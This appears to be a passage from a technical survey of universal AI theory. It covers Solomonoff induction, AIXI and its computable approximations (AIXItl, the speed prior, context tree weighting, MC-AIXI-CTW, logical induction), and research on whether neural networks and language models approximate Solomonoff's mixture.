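Game theorists had been looking for such a class since the early 1990s. Suppose two players repeatedly choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match and the other if they differ. Each player treats the other as a coin of unknown bias, predicts with Laplace's rule, and plays the best reply. The history then determines what each player will do next, so neither is a coin of any bias. We could add "players who use Laplace's rule" to both players' lists of hypotheses, but this would change how they behave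 and might put them outside the lists again. Finding a large class of policies that contains the best replies to its own mixtures is the *grain of truth problem*.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein's class contains every computable policy, as well as the best policy for every lower semicomputable choice of weights over the class. Each player's predictions of the others' actions therefore converge to the truth along the actual course of play.

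Agents that predict well don't necessarily act well, because those with dogmatic priors may never try anything new, even with an oracle. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein prove that agents that use Thompson sampling do better. They approach an approximate *Nash equilibrium* in any unknown computable multi-agent environment, given suitable discounting and enough exploration by the sampling itself. In this state, no agent could gain more than a small amount by changing its policy.

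In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) extend these results to a wider range of games, including ones in which players take turns. They show that the class also contains the strategies based on Thompson sampling, so players who use them can have a grain of truth about one another.

All of this assumes that the players consult the same oracle. Two agents with different oracles might fill in the missing probabilities differently, and then neither is guaranteed to be among the other's hypotheses. The agents also have unlimited computation, so faster hardware wouldn't help them. Wyeth and Hutter call the unlimited computation the main and serious limitation of AIXI with a reflective oracle, and say it isn't clear how such an agent would treat improvements to itself.

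### Agents that predict themselves

AIXI plans by searching through everything it might do later. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) introduced Self-AIXI, which replaces this search with a prediction of its own behaviour. Self-AIXI has one mixture over environments and another over policies, and it uses the second to predict its own actions. At each step it takes the action with the highest expected return, assuming it will behave as predicted afterwards.

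The earlier choice between L (always 0.5) and R (always 1 with probability 0.2, otherwise always 0) shows how the self-model affects what an agent does. With five steps left, an agent that expects to make good use of what it learns tries R. Now suppose the self-model predicts that the agent will choose at random on the last four steps, whatever it finds out. Those steps are then worth 1.4 in total whichever action the agent tries first, so starting with R is worth 1.6 and starting with L is worth 1.9. The agent therefore starts with L, because it doesn't expect to use what it would learn from R.

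Self-AIXI's guarantees therefore assume that the policies it considers possible for itself include an optimal one. Catt and colleagues left open how to arrange this. Wyeth and colleagues answered the question by using a reflective oracle to construct a self-predictive agent whose beliefs about its own policy are consistent.

Self-prediction is also relevant to the anvil problem. If an electrode makes the computer output "right" when the agent would have chosen "left", the actual output is useful evidence, because the policies in the mixture have to predict it. One of those policies can be "choose well until the current is on, then choose badly", a kind of hypothesis that AIXI lacks. An agent that expects to choose badly after an injury has a reason to avoid the injury, but it would still have to learn about this effect from damage that it survives.

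Self-AIXI's beliefs about its own policy are independent of its beliefs about the environment. Wyeth and Hutter show that independent weights give the same percept predictions as AIXI's usual mixture, up to a constant factor. The agent's own choices therefore give it no evidence about the world or anyone else in it.

### Universes that include the agent

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by researchers at Google and elsewhere, drops the assumption that the agent is independent of its environment. Its hypotheses, called *universes*, each describe the agent together with its surroundings, including any other agents and how they learn. The agent can therefore treat its own actions as evidence about the other agents.

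This matters most when agents resemble one another, as copies of the same AI model do. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In one version, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Suppose an agent gives weight 1/2 to a universe in which the other player is an exact copy that always makes the same choice, and weight 1/2 to one in which the other player tosses a fair coin. In both universes, the agent is equally likely to cooperate or defect, so its choice is no evidence about which universe it is in.

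| Agent's choice | Reward if the other is a copy | Expected reward if the other tosses a coin | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperate | 3 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| defect | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The agent cooperates, and would do so for any weight on the copy above 3/7. AIXI would defect, because it treats its own action as no evidence about the other player's, and defecting yields more reward whatever the other player does.

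Philosophers disagree about which answer is rational. *Causal decision theory* recommends defecting, because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's. *Evidential decision theory* recommends the action that is the best evidence of a good outcome, which is cooperation when the other player is a copy. The mathematics of universes doesn't settle this, since an agent could make the same joint predictions and still plan causally, but it does give a reason to expect the players' choices to be correlated. If an agent takes 1,000 bits to describe, a universe with two copies needs little more than 1,000 bits for both, while two unrelated agents of that size need 2,000. Weights that favour short programs therefore favour universes whose agents are alike. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that under such weights an agent's policy and its environment always share some information.

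The framework uses reflective oracles to give its agents a grain of truth, meaning that each agent's prior gives some weight to the true universe, which contains the agent. Under that condition, the agents converge to a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is approximately optimal under its own beliefs, including its beliefs about itself. These beliefs can be wrong about the consequences of actions the agent never takes. For example, an agent that is nearly certain it will cooperate bases its forecast of what would follow a defection on universes that have lost almost all their weight, and it never tests that forecast.

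These agents, too, have unlimited time and an oracle to compute their predictions. The universe contains a description of what the agent does, but computing it uses none of the universe's time or memory. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed a more physical model in 2012. In its most extreme version, the agent is just a set of bits on the tape of the machine that runs the environment, which can overwrite them like any others. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little about what an agent is.

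## Why no computable method can do the same

Solomonoff's predictor learns every computable sequence, but no computer can run it. In 1963 Hilary Putnam proved that no computable method can offer the same guarantee. His target was Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, which aimed to define how strongly any body of evidence supports any prediction. Sterkenburg explains in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (2018) that Putnam took Carnap's project to be a plan for a "universal learning machine".

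### A sequence that defeats the predictor

Take any computable predictor and build a sequence against it:

1. Give the predictor the bits so far (none at the start) and compute its probability that the next bit is a 1.
2. If that probability is 1/2 or more, make the next bit a 0. Otherwise make it a 1.
3. Add the bit to the sequence and go back to step 1.

The program for this sequence is the predictor plus a few extra instructions, so the sequence is computable. But the predictor never gives more than 1/2 to the bit that comes, so its log loss is at least one bit at every step, forever. (If we can compute the probabilities only to within a small error, the predictor may give the right bit slightly more than 1/2, but it still never learns.)

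The construction gives 010101… against Laplace's rule. The rule's first prediction is 1/2, so the first bit is a 0. Its probability for a 1 is then 1/3, so the second bit is a 1, which brings the prediction back to 1/2. We could repair the rule by mixing it equally with "repeat 01". The mixture first gives a 1 probability 1/4, so the construction starts with a 1. That eliminates "repeat 01", and the sequence becomes 10 followed by 01 forever. We can add this sequence to the mixture, but the result is still a computable predictor, so the construction gives a bad sequence for it too.

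Carnap could avoid Putnam's argument by requiring less of an inductive method. Putnam wanted the method to detect any computable pattern, such as 1s at exactly the prime-numbered positions. Carnap replied that no physicist would seriously consider a law like that.

Putnam thought that ordinary science could do what Carnap's formulas couldn't. Scientists can keep the first proposed hypothesis that fits the data and move to the next one when it fails. They will eventually settle on the true hypothesis if it is computable, provided that someone proposes it. Sterkenburg, drawing on earlier work by Kevin Kelly and colleagues, answers that this success depends entirely on that proviso. No program can list every computable hypothesis without also listing some that stop making predictions. If the proposals come from outside the method, a Bayesian mixture can use them too.

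### How Levin's wider class helps, and where it fails

By a similar argument, no program can list all the computable functions that give an answer for every whole number. If one could list them as $f_1, f_2, \dots$, then $g(i)=f_i(i)+1$ would be such a function too, but it would differ from each $f_i$ at the number $i$, so it couldn't be on the list. The contradiction disappears if we list all programs, including those that sometimes run forever. Then $g$ may be on the list, say as $f_7$, but any value of $g(7)$ would have to satisfy $g(7)=g(7)+1$, so the program for $g$ never halts on 7.

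Levin's semimeasures avoid the contradiction in the same way. Their mixture $M$ is also one of them and dominates them all, so it seems to satisfy weaker versions of both of Putnam's demands.

To forecast the next bit, however, we need the quotient $M(x1)/M(x)$, and no program can approximate this from below. Sterkenburg gives a short proof. Suppose that a program could do so, and use it as follows:

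1. Approximate, in parallel, the probability of another 1 after 1, after 11, after 111 and so on. The sequence of endless 1s is computable, so $M$ learns it, and some estimate must eventually exceed 1/2.
2. Write down the string of 1s for which this happened, and put a 0 after it.
3. Do the same with further 1s after that 0. The sequence that continues with 1s forever is again computable, so an estimate will exceed 1/2 again. Put another 0 there, and repeat.

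The result is a computable sequence with infinitely many 0s, and $M$ gives each of those 0s a probability below 1/2. But $M$ learns every computable sequence, so the program can't exist.

The proof depends on the estimates never falling. Once one of them exceeds 1/2, the true value does too, so writing the 0 is safe. An estimate that is merely limit computable could exceed 1/2 and later drop back.

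Leike and Hutter had proved the result earlier, from the fact that unnormalised $M$ can fail to learn repeated bits.

Accepting limit computable predictors as legitimate methods does not give us a best method, because Putnam's construction, applied to any limit computable predictor, produces a limit computable sequence that the predictor never learns. Sterkenburg notes that the same happens at every higher level of uncomputability. $M$ is the best method in a class only if we define the class by the computability of the underlying semimeasures instead of the forecasts, and it is hard to see why that should determine what counts as a possible method.

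### How far AIXI is from computable

Some functions are beyond even limit computability. To reach the next level, we give the computer a device that solves the halting problem for ordinary programs and ask what it can then compute in the limit. A stronger device, which solves the halting problem for computers with the first device, gives the level after that. Leike and Hutter placed the theories on this scale in their paper on Solomonoff induction and in *On the Computability of AIXI*:

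| Quantity | Upper limit on difficulty | Ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| $M$'s probability for a string | lower semicomputable | computable |
| $M$'s predictions, normalised or not | limit computable | lower semicomputable |
| AIXI's actions, within a fixed tolerance | limit computable | computable (on some reference machines) |
| AIXI's exact actions | one level above limit computable | computable |
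| AIXI's exact actions under the older value formula, with an infinite horizon | two levels above | limit computable (on some reference machines) |

The proof that AIXI is uncomputable on every reference machine resembles Putnam's. If a program could compute AIXI's actions, another program could use it to run an environment that gives reward 0 as long as the agent acts as AIXI would, and reward 1 forever after the first deviation. Suppose this environment has weight $2^{-10}$. AIXI never deviates from its own policy, by definition, so it would keep getting reward 0 and learn to expect almost no reward from continuing. But the environment fits everything that has happened, so its weight never falls below $2^{-10}$. If the best possible future is worth 1, the value of deviating never falls below $2^{-10}$ either. At some point deviating would therefore have a higher value than continuing. AIXI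 always takes an action with the highest value, so it would have to deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

AIXI's exact actions are harder to compute than $M$'s predictions because of ties. If two actions are both worth exactly 0.5, the order of their estimated values may keep reversing forever, and the provisional choice may keep changing with it. An agent that switches only when another action's estimated value is more than 0.01 higher will eventually settle on one action, and will lose at most about 0.01 on that choice. Leike and Hutter show that this tolerance can shrink toward zero over time, so the agent loses very little by accepting near-optimal actions.

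The older formula is even harder to compute because it counts only futures in which the percepts never stop, and no finite run of a program can confirm that. Deleting from $M$ the programs that stop producing output causes the same problem. The remaining mixture makes proper predictions, but on some reference machines those predictions are not even limit computable.

### Why a powerful predictor can't be short

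In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Legg proves that no short algorithm can learn every sequence of complexity up to a million bits, even with unlimited time and data. Such an algorithm would have been good enough for most purposes, even without learning every computable sequence.

Legg's predictors predict the next bit of a sequence. A predictor has learned a sequence once it stops making mistakes. For any predictor, we can build a sequence on which it is always wrong by making each bit the opposite of its prediction. The program for this sequence is the predictor plus an instruction to flip its predictions. If the instruction takes 50 bits, a predictor of 1,000 bits fails to learn some sequence with a complexity of at most 1,050 bits. So a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to a million bits must have a complexity of at least about 999,950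 bits.

Short predictors can still learn some very complex sequences. For example, a predictor that always outputs 0 learns any sequence that is all 0s from some point on, even if it starts with a million random bits.

Legg also shows that a predictor slightly longer than $n$ bits can learn every sequence of complexity up to $n$. Nearly all its length encodes the number of programs of up to $n$ bits that print forever. The predictor runs all programs of up to $n$ bits in parallel until that many have printed one more bit than it has seen so far. With enough data, only programs that print forever can get that far, and the predictor uses one that matches the data to predict the next bit. No algorithm can compute the number of programs that print forever for every $n$, because that would solve the halting problem. The extra length therefore stores facts about programs that the predictor can't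 learn from its data.

We couldn't prove that such a predictor works, either. Suppose a short program searched through all proofs for one showing that some predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$, and printed the first such predictor it found. The program would be a short description of that predictor, which Legg's theorem rules out for large $n$. So if our axioms prove only truths, no such proof exists beyond some value of $n$, which Legg estimates at around 1,000 bits. Legg concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

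More encouragingly, the same paper shows that a single short predictor learns every sequence whose $n$th bit some program can print within $2^n$ steps once $n$ is large enough. Any sequence it fails to learn is therefore extremely slow to compute, and we are unlikely to meet one. But the predictor is also far too slow to use. To predict the 101st bit, it runs about $2^{101}$ programs for $2^{101}$ steps each, or about $6\times10^{60}$ steps in all.

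Limiting the predictor's time brings the problem back. A predictor that needs a second for each bit fails on the sequence made by flipping each of its predictions, and since flipping a bit takes almost no time, that sequence takes barely more than a second per bit to produce. Legg's theorem therefore allows a short algorithm that learns all quickly computable sequences, but that algorithm cannot itself be quick.

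### Knowing what a hypothesis implies

Solomonoff induction also assumes that we know every consequence of a hypothesis at once. Suppose the data so far are a thousand 0s. According to one hypothesis, the next bit is a 1 if the $10^{100}$th decimal digit of $\pi$ is a 7, and a 0 otherwise. This is a short program with a definite prediction, but nobody has the time to run it. Someone who fully accepts the hypothesis would sensibly assign a probability of about 1/10 to a 1. In Solomonoff's mixture, the hypothesis assigns it a probability of 0 or 1, depending on the digit.

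Ordinary probability theory doesn't permit the answer 1/10. As Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) note in *Logical Induction*, if one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. Every statement implies every mathematical truth, so if the digit is a 7, "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. A finite reasoner has to treat both "the digit is a 7" and "the digit is not a 7" as possible, although one of them is logically impossible.

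*Logical Induction* describes a way of doing this that replaces hypotheses with traders in a market. The market has a share for every statement in a formal language. Each share is worth $1 if its statement is true and nothing if it is false, and its price is the reasoner's probability for the statement. A theorem prover slowly settles which statements are true. A trader is any strategy for buying and selling that a program can carry out in a reasonable time. (The formal definition requires polynomial time, but *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) adds that this isn't crucial.) The prices must prevent any trader from making unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

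One trader might buy shares in "this digit of $\pi$ is a 7" for later and later digits whenever the price is below 9 cents. If about a tenth of these digits are 7s, the trader makes at least a cent per share on average. Its profits would be unlimited if the price stayed that low, so the price must rise. A second trader that sells above 11 cents keeps the price from staying above that level. If no fast program can predict the digits any better, the price approaches 10 cents.

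Another trader might know only that a certain program can't output both 0 and 1. If the shares "it outputs 0" and "it outputs 1" each cost 80 cents, the trader can sell one of each for $1.60 and pay out at most $1, making at least 60 cents without knowing what the program does. If it could keep finding such pairs, its profits would be unlimited, so the market's prices come to follow the rule long before anyone runs the programs.

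These traders bet on a few statements and ignore the rest, much like the specialists and the gamblers in Kosoy's forecaster. Unlike them, the traders bet on mathematics as well as observations.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable algorithm can set such prices. Putnam's argument still applies. Because the prices are computable, we can build a computable sequence in which every bit cost 50 cents or less on the day it was due. A trader that could compute those bits in time would buy them all and make unlimited profits, so the market's guarantee implies that no fast trader can compute them in time. The prices dominate $M$, but only in the limit, after unlimited time to compute the price of each statement.

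The algorithm is also far from practical. Garrabrant and colleagues say that it uses resources inefficiently, doesn't select which questions to work on, and has only poor bounds on how fast it learns. It is better seen as an alternative ideal that allows uncertainty about mathematics than as a usable substitute for Solomonoff induction.

### When to stop approximating

$M$'s predictions and near-optimal AIXI are both limit computable, which is Leike and Hutter's minimum standard for an ideal. Leike and Hutter also construct a limit computable agent, based on BayesExp, that is weakly asymptotically optimal.

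Sterkenburg objects that a forecaster must eventually stop approximating and announce a prediction. If a computable rule sets the stopping point, such as "run for a million steps per bit", then the rule and the approximation together form a computable predictor. By Putnam's argument, there is a computable sequence that this predictor never learns. If no computable rule sets the stopping point, then no computer can carry out the method.

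Running the computation for longer may not give a better prediction. Suppose that the estimates of $M(x0)$ and $M(x1)$ are both 0.01 at first, so the predicted probability of a 1 is 1/2. More computation raises the second estimate to 0.03 and the prediction to 3/4. If the first estimate then also rises to 0.03 and both stay there, the true prediction is 1/2, so the earlier increase moved the prediction away from the correct value. We can't tell from the procedure which stage it has reached.

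Defenders can again reply that an ideal need not be a procedure anyone follows, but Sterkenburg doubts that $M$ gives much guidance even as an ideal to approximate. Any computable method counts as an approximation of $M$ under some choice of universal machine and time limit, so the advice to approximate $M$ rules out no computable method until someone also chooses a machine. Every approximation also loses the guarantee of learning all computable sequences, which was the reason for admiring $M$.

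The objection refutes the claim that limit computability makes $M$ usable, but some stopping rules are still better than others. Legg's short predictor follows a computable stopping rule and learns every sequence that a program can produce within the $2^n$ limit. Replacing $2^n$ with a faster-growing computable limit gives a predictor that also learns sequences that take longer to compute. Extra computation can therefore increase the range of sequences a predictor is certain to learn, but the predictor always needs more time than it takes to compute those sequences.

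## Approximations: bounded programs, context trees and trained networks

Any version of Solomonoff induction or AIXI that runs on a real computer has to leave out most programs. One can limit the programs' length and running time, replace them with simpler hypotheses whose calculations can be shared, or train a network to imitate the mixture's predictions. Each choice changes the set of hypotheses and weakens the guarantee.

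### AIXItl: the best program with a proof

Hutter's AIXItl considers only programs of at most $l$ bits and allows each one $t$ steps per decision. An agent that kept AIXI's formula but restricted its mixture to environments within these limits would still search every possible future, so it would be sure to match only agents that search just as exhaustively. That is a weak guarantee, because a chess program that searches exhaustively plays badly when it has only a reasonable amount of time.

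AIXItl uses programs as candidate policies instead of hypotheses about the world. At each step, every program outputs an action and an estimate of future reward, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate.

A program could be selected because it overstates its expected reward. Before it starts, AIXItl therefore searches all proofs of up to $l_P$ bits, and keeps a program only if one of them shows that the program's reward estimate never exceeds its true expected reward under AIXI's universal mixture. Suppose that one program outputs action L with an estimate of 5, another outputs R with an estimate of 9 but has no proof, and a third outputs R with an estimate of 6 and has a proof. AIXItl discards the second and follows the third.

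The universal mixture keeps all its hypotheses, but AIXItl never computes it. The mixture appears only in the statements to be proved. If rewards can't be negative, a finite calculation can prove such a statement. Running a few environments for a limited time shows that they contribute at least a certain amount of reward, and all the others can only add to it. (The formula omits the division by the probability of the history, which is the same for every program.)

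AIXItl is guaranteed to act on a claim at least as high as that of any program within the limits that has a short enough proof. Each decision takes about $2^l\cdot t$ steps. With $l=100$ and $t=10^6$, that is about $10^{36}$ steps, or 40 billion years at $10^{18}$ steps per second. The search for proofs comes first and takes about $l_P^2\cdot2^{l_P}$ steps. For proofs of 1,000 bits, that is about $10^{307}$ steps, and a proof is usually much longer than the program it concerns.

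The guarantee also has limits that faster hardware wouldn't remove. AIXItl ignores a program that acts well but has no short proof of its worth. The chosen program can also change at every step, so one program may have to take over partway through another's strategy.

### Charging for running time

A fixed limit excludes a program that needs one step too many. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *speed prior*, published in 2002, instead lowers a program's weight gradually as its running time grows. A simple version of the idea is

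$$S(x)=\sum_{\text{minimal } p:\;U(p)=x*}\frac{2^{-\text{length}(p)}}{t(p,x)},$$

where $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps that $p$ takes to print $x$. Doubling the running time lowers the weight as much as one extra bit of length does. A 100-bit program that takes $2^{60}$ steps therefore has the same weight as a 140-bit program that takes $2^{20}$.

Every program stays in the sum, but slow ones count for little. Together, the programs that need more than $T$ steps add at most $1/T$, so we can compute $S(x)$ to any accuracy by running programs for long enough and ignoring the rest. This doesn't work for $M$, because a program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may still contribute its full weight.

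Dominance now gives a weaker bound. If a 100-bit program prints the first $n$ bits of a sequence in $n^2$ steps, the total log loss is at most $100+2\log_2 n$ bits, or about 140 bits after a million symbols and 180 after a trillion. The average loss per symbol still tends to zero, but the bound on the total keeps growing. If the program takes $2^n$ steps, the bound is $100+n$ bits, which is no better than the loss from guessing by coin toss.

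The computation is still far too slow. Many strings of $n$ bits have a probability of about $2^{-n}$ or less, so comparing two continuations in the straightforward way means running programs for more than $2^n$ steps. Genewein and colleagues say that versions of AIXI with a speed prior remain impractical.

### Context trees

We can make prediction fast by giving up general programs. *Context tree weighting*, a data-compression method from 1995, assumes that the next bit depends only on the last few bits, up to a maximum number called the depth.

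Each hypothesis is a tree of questions about the recent past. The first question is whether the last bit was 0 or 1, the second is about the bit before that, and so on. Some branches may have more questions than others. The answers along a branch define a context, and the hypothesis predicts the next bit from the bits that have followed that context before. If $k$ of those $n$ bits were 1s, it gives the next 1 a probability of $(k+\tfrac12)/(n+1)$. This formula is called the *Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator* and is closely related to Laplace's rule.

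There are many such trees. A tree with a maximum depth of $d+1$ either asks nothing, or asks one question and continues on each side with a tree of maximum depth $d$. If $N_d$ is the number of trees for depth $d$, then $N_{d+1}=N_d^2+1$:

| Maximum depth | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of trees | 1 | 2 | 5 | 26 | 677 | 458,330 |

The method averages over all of them without listing them. For a context $s$, let $E(s)$ be the probability that the estimator gives to all the bits that have followed $s$ so far. The weighted probability $P(s)$ is

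$$P(s)=\tfrac12\,E(s)+\tfrac12\,P(0s)\,P(1s),$$

where $0s$ and $1s$ are the two contexts that extend $s$ one bit further into the past. At the maximum depth, $P(s)$ is just $E(s)$. The first term covers the trees that stop at $s$, and the second covers those that ask another question. For the empty context, $P$ is the mixture's probability for all the data, and multiplying it out gives one term for each tree.

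A new bit changes the counts only for the contexts it follows, one at each depth. With a maximum depth of 5, the method therefore updates six of the 63 nodes per bit while averaging over 458,330 hypotheses. It can do this because the trees share parts, much as the factored lists of laws did. The count for "after 01", for example, is the same in every tree that uses it.

For example, suppose the depth is 1 and the data are 01010101, with a 1 before the first bit. The tree that ignores the previous bit pools four 0s and four 1s, and gives the data a probability of about 0.001. If a tree instead splits the data by the previous bit, it has only 0s after a 1 and only 1s after a 0, and gives the data a probability of $0.273\times0.273$, or about 0.075. This second tree now has 98.6% of the weight, and the mixture gives a probability of 0.89 that the next bit is 0.

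A tree's starting weight is halved for each node it has above the maximum depth. With a maximum depth of 5, a tree has at most 31 such nodes, so on any sequence the mixture loses at most 31 bits more than the best tree. An ordinary computer can therefore achieve the same kind of guarantee as Solomonoff's.

But the guarantee compares the method only with other trees. Suppose the data repeat 0000001 forever. At depth 5, the context 00000 is followed by 0 half the time and by 1 the other half, so the method loses about two bits for every seven it predicts. A depth of 6 solves this, but fails in the same way if we add another 0 to the pattern. Both patterns have short programs, so Solomonoff's mixture has a finite total loss on either.

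### An agent built from context trees

In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) built what they call the first computationally feasible approximation to AIXI. The agent, usually known as MC-AIXI-CTW, replaces AIXI's mixture over all programs with context trees and its full search through possible futures with random sampling.

The full search is infeasible even for small problems. With 64 combinations of action and percept at each step, there are about $10^{18}$ possible ten-step futures. The agent instead uses its own mixture to simulate some of these futures and averages the reward that followed each action. As the number of simulations grows, these averages converge to the values that the full search would give.

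Within a simulation, the mixture updates on the imagined percepts. In the earlier choice, L always gives 0.5 and R gives either 0 or 1. If R gives 1 in a simulation, the mixture predicts more reward from R for the rest of that simulation. The sampled averages can therefore include the value of finding out what R does, as AIXI's formula does.

Veness and colleagues also give a guarantee for mixtures over any list of environments, whether or not the true one is on the list. For every sequence of actions, the total expected squared error of the mixture's predictions over $n$ steps is at most

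$$\min_{\rho}\Big[\ln\frac{1}{w_\rho}+D_n(\mu\,\|\,\rho)\Big],$$

where $w_\rho$ is the starting weight of environment $\rho$, and $D_n(\mu\,\|\,\rho)$ is the expected extra log loss of $\rho$ compared with the true environment $\mu$, in natural logarithms. For example, suppose that some $\rho$ has a weight of $e^{-10}$ and loses 0.001 more per step than $\mu$. Over 10,000 steps the total squared error is then at most $10+10=20$, or an average of 0.002 per step. Veness and colleagues point out the converse too. If the mixture predicts badly, the list contains no good model of the environment.

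The theorem is about prediction, so it doesn't ensure that the agent explores enough or runs enough simulations. Veness and colleagues got encouraging experimental results in several environments that involve chance and that the agent can only partly observe. They regard AIXI as a principle that defines the best behaviour with unlimited computation and helps in designing practical algorithms.

That hope has been only partly realised. Genewein and colleagues count MC-AIXI-CTW among the more sophisticated approximations, but concede that universal AI theory has arguably not been the main driver of modern AI.

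### Networks trained on random programs

A neural network can learn to imitate the predictions of the mixture $M$ without storing any hypotheses. If we feed coin tosses to a universal machine, $M$ gives the probabilities of its outputs. A network trained to predict these outputs minimises its average log loss by matching $M$'s predictions.

The earlier example with three programs shows how this works. "Repeat 01", the fair-coin sampler and "010101, then zeros" had weights in the ratio 16 to 64 to 1. Suppose we draw 81,000 programs in these proportions and keep only the outputs that begin with 010101:

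| Program | Times drawn | Outputs beginning 010101 | Of these, next bit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| repeat 01 | 16,000 | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| fair-coin sampler | 64,000 | about 1,000 | about 500 |
| 010101, then zeros | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The next bit is 0 in 17,500 of the 18,000 cases, or 35/36, which is the mixture's prediction. A network that learns this frequency makes the same prediction as Bayesian updating without being given the three programs or their weights.

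Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues tried this with a universal machine in 2024. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* reports that they trained several kinds of network on the machine's outputs, and that Transformers, the type used in language models, predicted best. The Transformers did worse on sequences whose lengths were absent from the training data, which later work attributes to the way they encoded positions.

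In practice, the training programs have to stop within some time limit, so the network can at best learn a time-limited version of $M$. Training will also miss rare programs, since a billion random draws will almost certainly not include a particular program with 100 bits of code. $M$ still gives that program a weight of $2^{-100}$, which limits $M$'s extra loss on the program's output to 100 bits. The network may or may not generalise to that output, and no theorem limits its loss if it doesn't. A context tree keeps dominance for a small class, but whether the network has it must be tested by experiment.

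### Language models as approximations

Language models learn from human text instead of random programs, but several researchers have also described them as approximations to Solomonoff induction. Nathan Young and Michael Witbrock proposed this for Transformers. Jun Wan and Lingrui Mei went further, arguing that standard language-model training approximates Solomonoff's mixture. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) says that a later version of Wan and Mei's argument explicitly assumes that the computable substitute it constructs is already close to Solomonoff's mixture. The later version depends heavily on this assumption.

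Wan and Mei also found that a model improves more from extra training on examples it had predicted badly than on ones it predicted well. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* explains this as a larger Bayesian update. But almost any method that learns from its errors would show the same effect, so the finding is weak evidence for a connection with Solomonoff induction in particular.

Genewein and colleagues suggest more generally that training a large model to predict internet-scale data is a resource-limited approximation of universal compression, and that adding planning to such a predictor would follow AIXI's approach. They describe this argument as incomplete and inconclusive, and note weaknesses in present models, including in learning from continuing experience, handling very long contexts and planning robustly.

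Zenil and colleagues reject the comparison. They argue that training on log loss only fits a model to the probabilities in its data, so it doesn't by itself produce a mixture weighted by program length. This is right, but it doesn't conflict with the training on random programs, because there the data supply those weights.

They also tested 26 versions of language models, with between 0.8 and 35 billion parameters, on streams of digits from a class of 177,591 programs. They compared the models with the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator, the counting rule that context trees use. A mixture that gives this rule a weight of 0.1 can never fall more than $\log_2 10$, or 3.32 bits, behind it. After 24 digits, the best language model was 4.5 bits behind the rule, the median was 36.5 bits behind and the worst was 128 bits behind.

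So none of these models behaved like a mixture with a weight of 0.1 on the counting rule. Over 256 digits, however, the three best models settled at 7 to 13 bits behind the rule, while the others kept falling further behind. As Zenil and colleagues acknowledge, a mixture could settle like this if it gave the rule a smaller weight. Gaps of 7 to 13 bits correspond to weights between 1/128 and about 1/8,000. Zenil and colleagues don't regard the frontier systems Fable and Astra as purely statistical language models, and consider them better candidates for higher forms of induction, though still limited ones.

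### Simplicity in untrained networks

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* offers another comparison, using untrained networks that compute *Boolean functions*, which give a yes-or-no answer for each combination of yes-or-no inputs. Seven inputs have 128 combinations, so we can write each function as a string of 128 bits. Each of the $2^{128}$ possible functions is a hypothesis, and its weight is the share of randomly chosen parameter settings that produce it.

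A network's parameter settings are like programs in Solomonoff's theory, and many of them can produce the same function. As Sterkenburg describes the result, the share of settings that produce a given function is roughly $2^{-\tilde K}$, where $\tilde K$ is the function's complexity measured by a common compression algorithm. These shares changed little when the experimenters sampled the parameters from a different distribution.

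The resemblance to the weights $2^{-K}$ is striking, but the class of functions is very different. It is finite, and its functions only label a fixed set of inputs, whereas Solomonoff's hypotheses predict endless sequences. The experiment also doesn't provide a bound like the one for dominance over all programs.

*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) instead starts from the ideal, describing its network as an attempt to approximate the best possible compressor, which it treats as equivalent to Solomonoff's predictor. The Hutter Prize, a competition to compress a file of Wikipedia text, inspired the work.

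### Hypotheses written by a language model

A language model can also supply the hypotheses. In *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty*, Barber, Young and colleagues (2025) used the older model GPT-4 to solve puzzles in which a hidden rule changes one small grid of coloured cells into another. From several examples, GPT-4 wrote six possible rules in English, such as "objects move to the centre of the grid".

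The method gives each rule a score equal to its simplicity times its accuracy. Accuracy is the share of cells that the rule gets right in the examples. Simplicity falls in a straight line from 1 for the shortest description to 0 for the longest. The prediction for each cell is then a weighted vote. Barber and colleagues compared this with standard Bayesian averaging with equal starting weights:

| Puzzle | Number of rules | Simplicity times accuracy | Bayesian averaging |
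|---|---|---|---|
| Columns shift up or down | 6 | 64% of cells right | 48% |
| Shape moves to the centre | 6 | 100% | 100% |
| Columns shift, more rules | 20 | 60% | 64% |

The grids have 25 cells, so the first method got four more cells right in the first puzzle and one fewer in the third. Three puzzles are too few to show which method is better.

The scoring also differs from Solomonoff's in ways that affect the result. The simplicity score falls to 0 for the longest rule in a set, so that rule gets almost no weight, however accurate it is. In the second puzzle, Bayesian averaging gave three rules the same weight of 0.198, but the simplicity score gave one of them only 0.021. The scoring also gives accuracy too little influence. A rule that gets 90% of cells right scores only 1.5 times as much as an equally simple rule that gets 60% right, however many examples there are, whereas under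 Bayes' rule each further example would increase that ratio.

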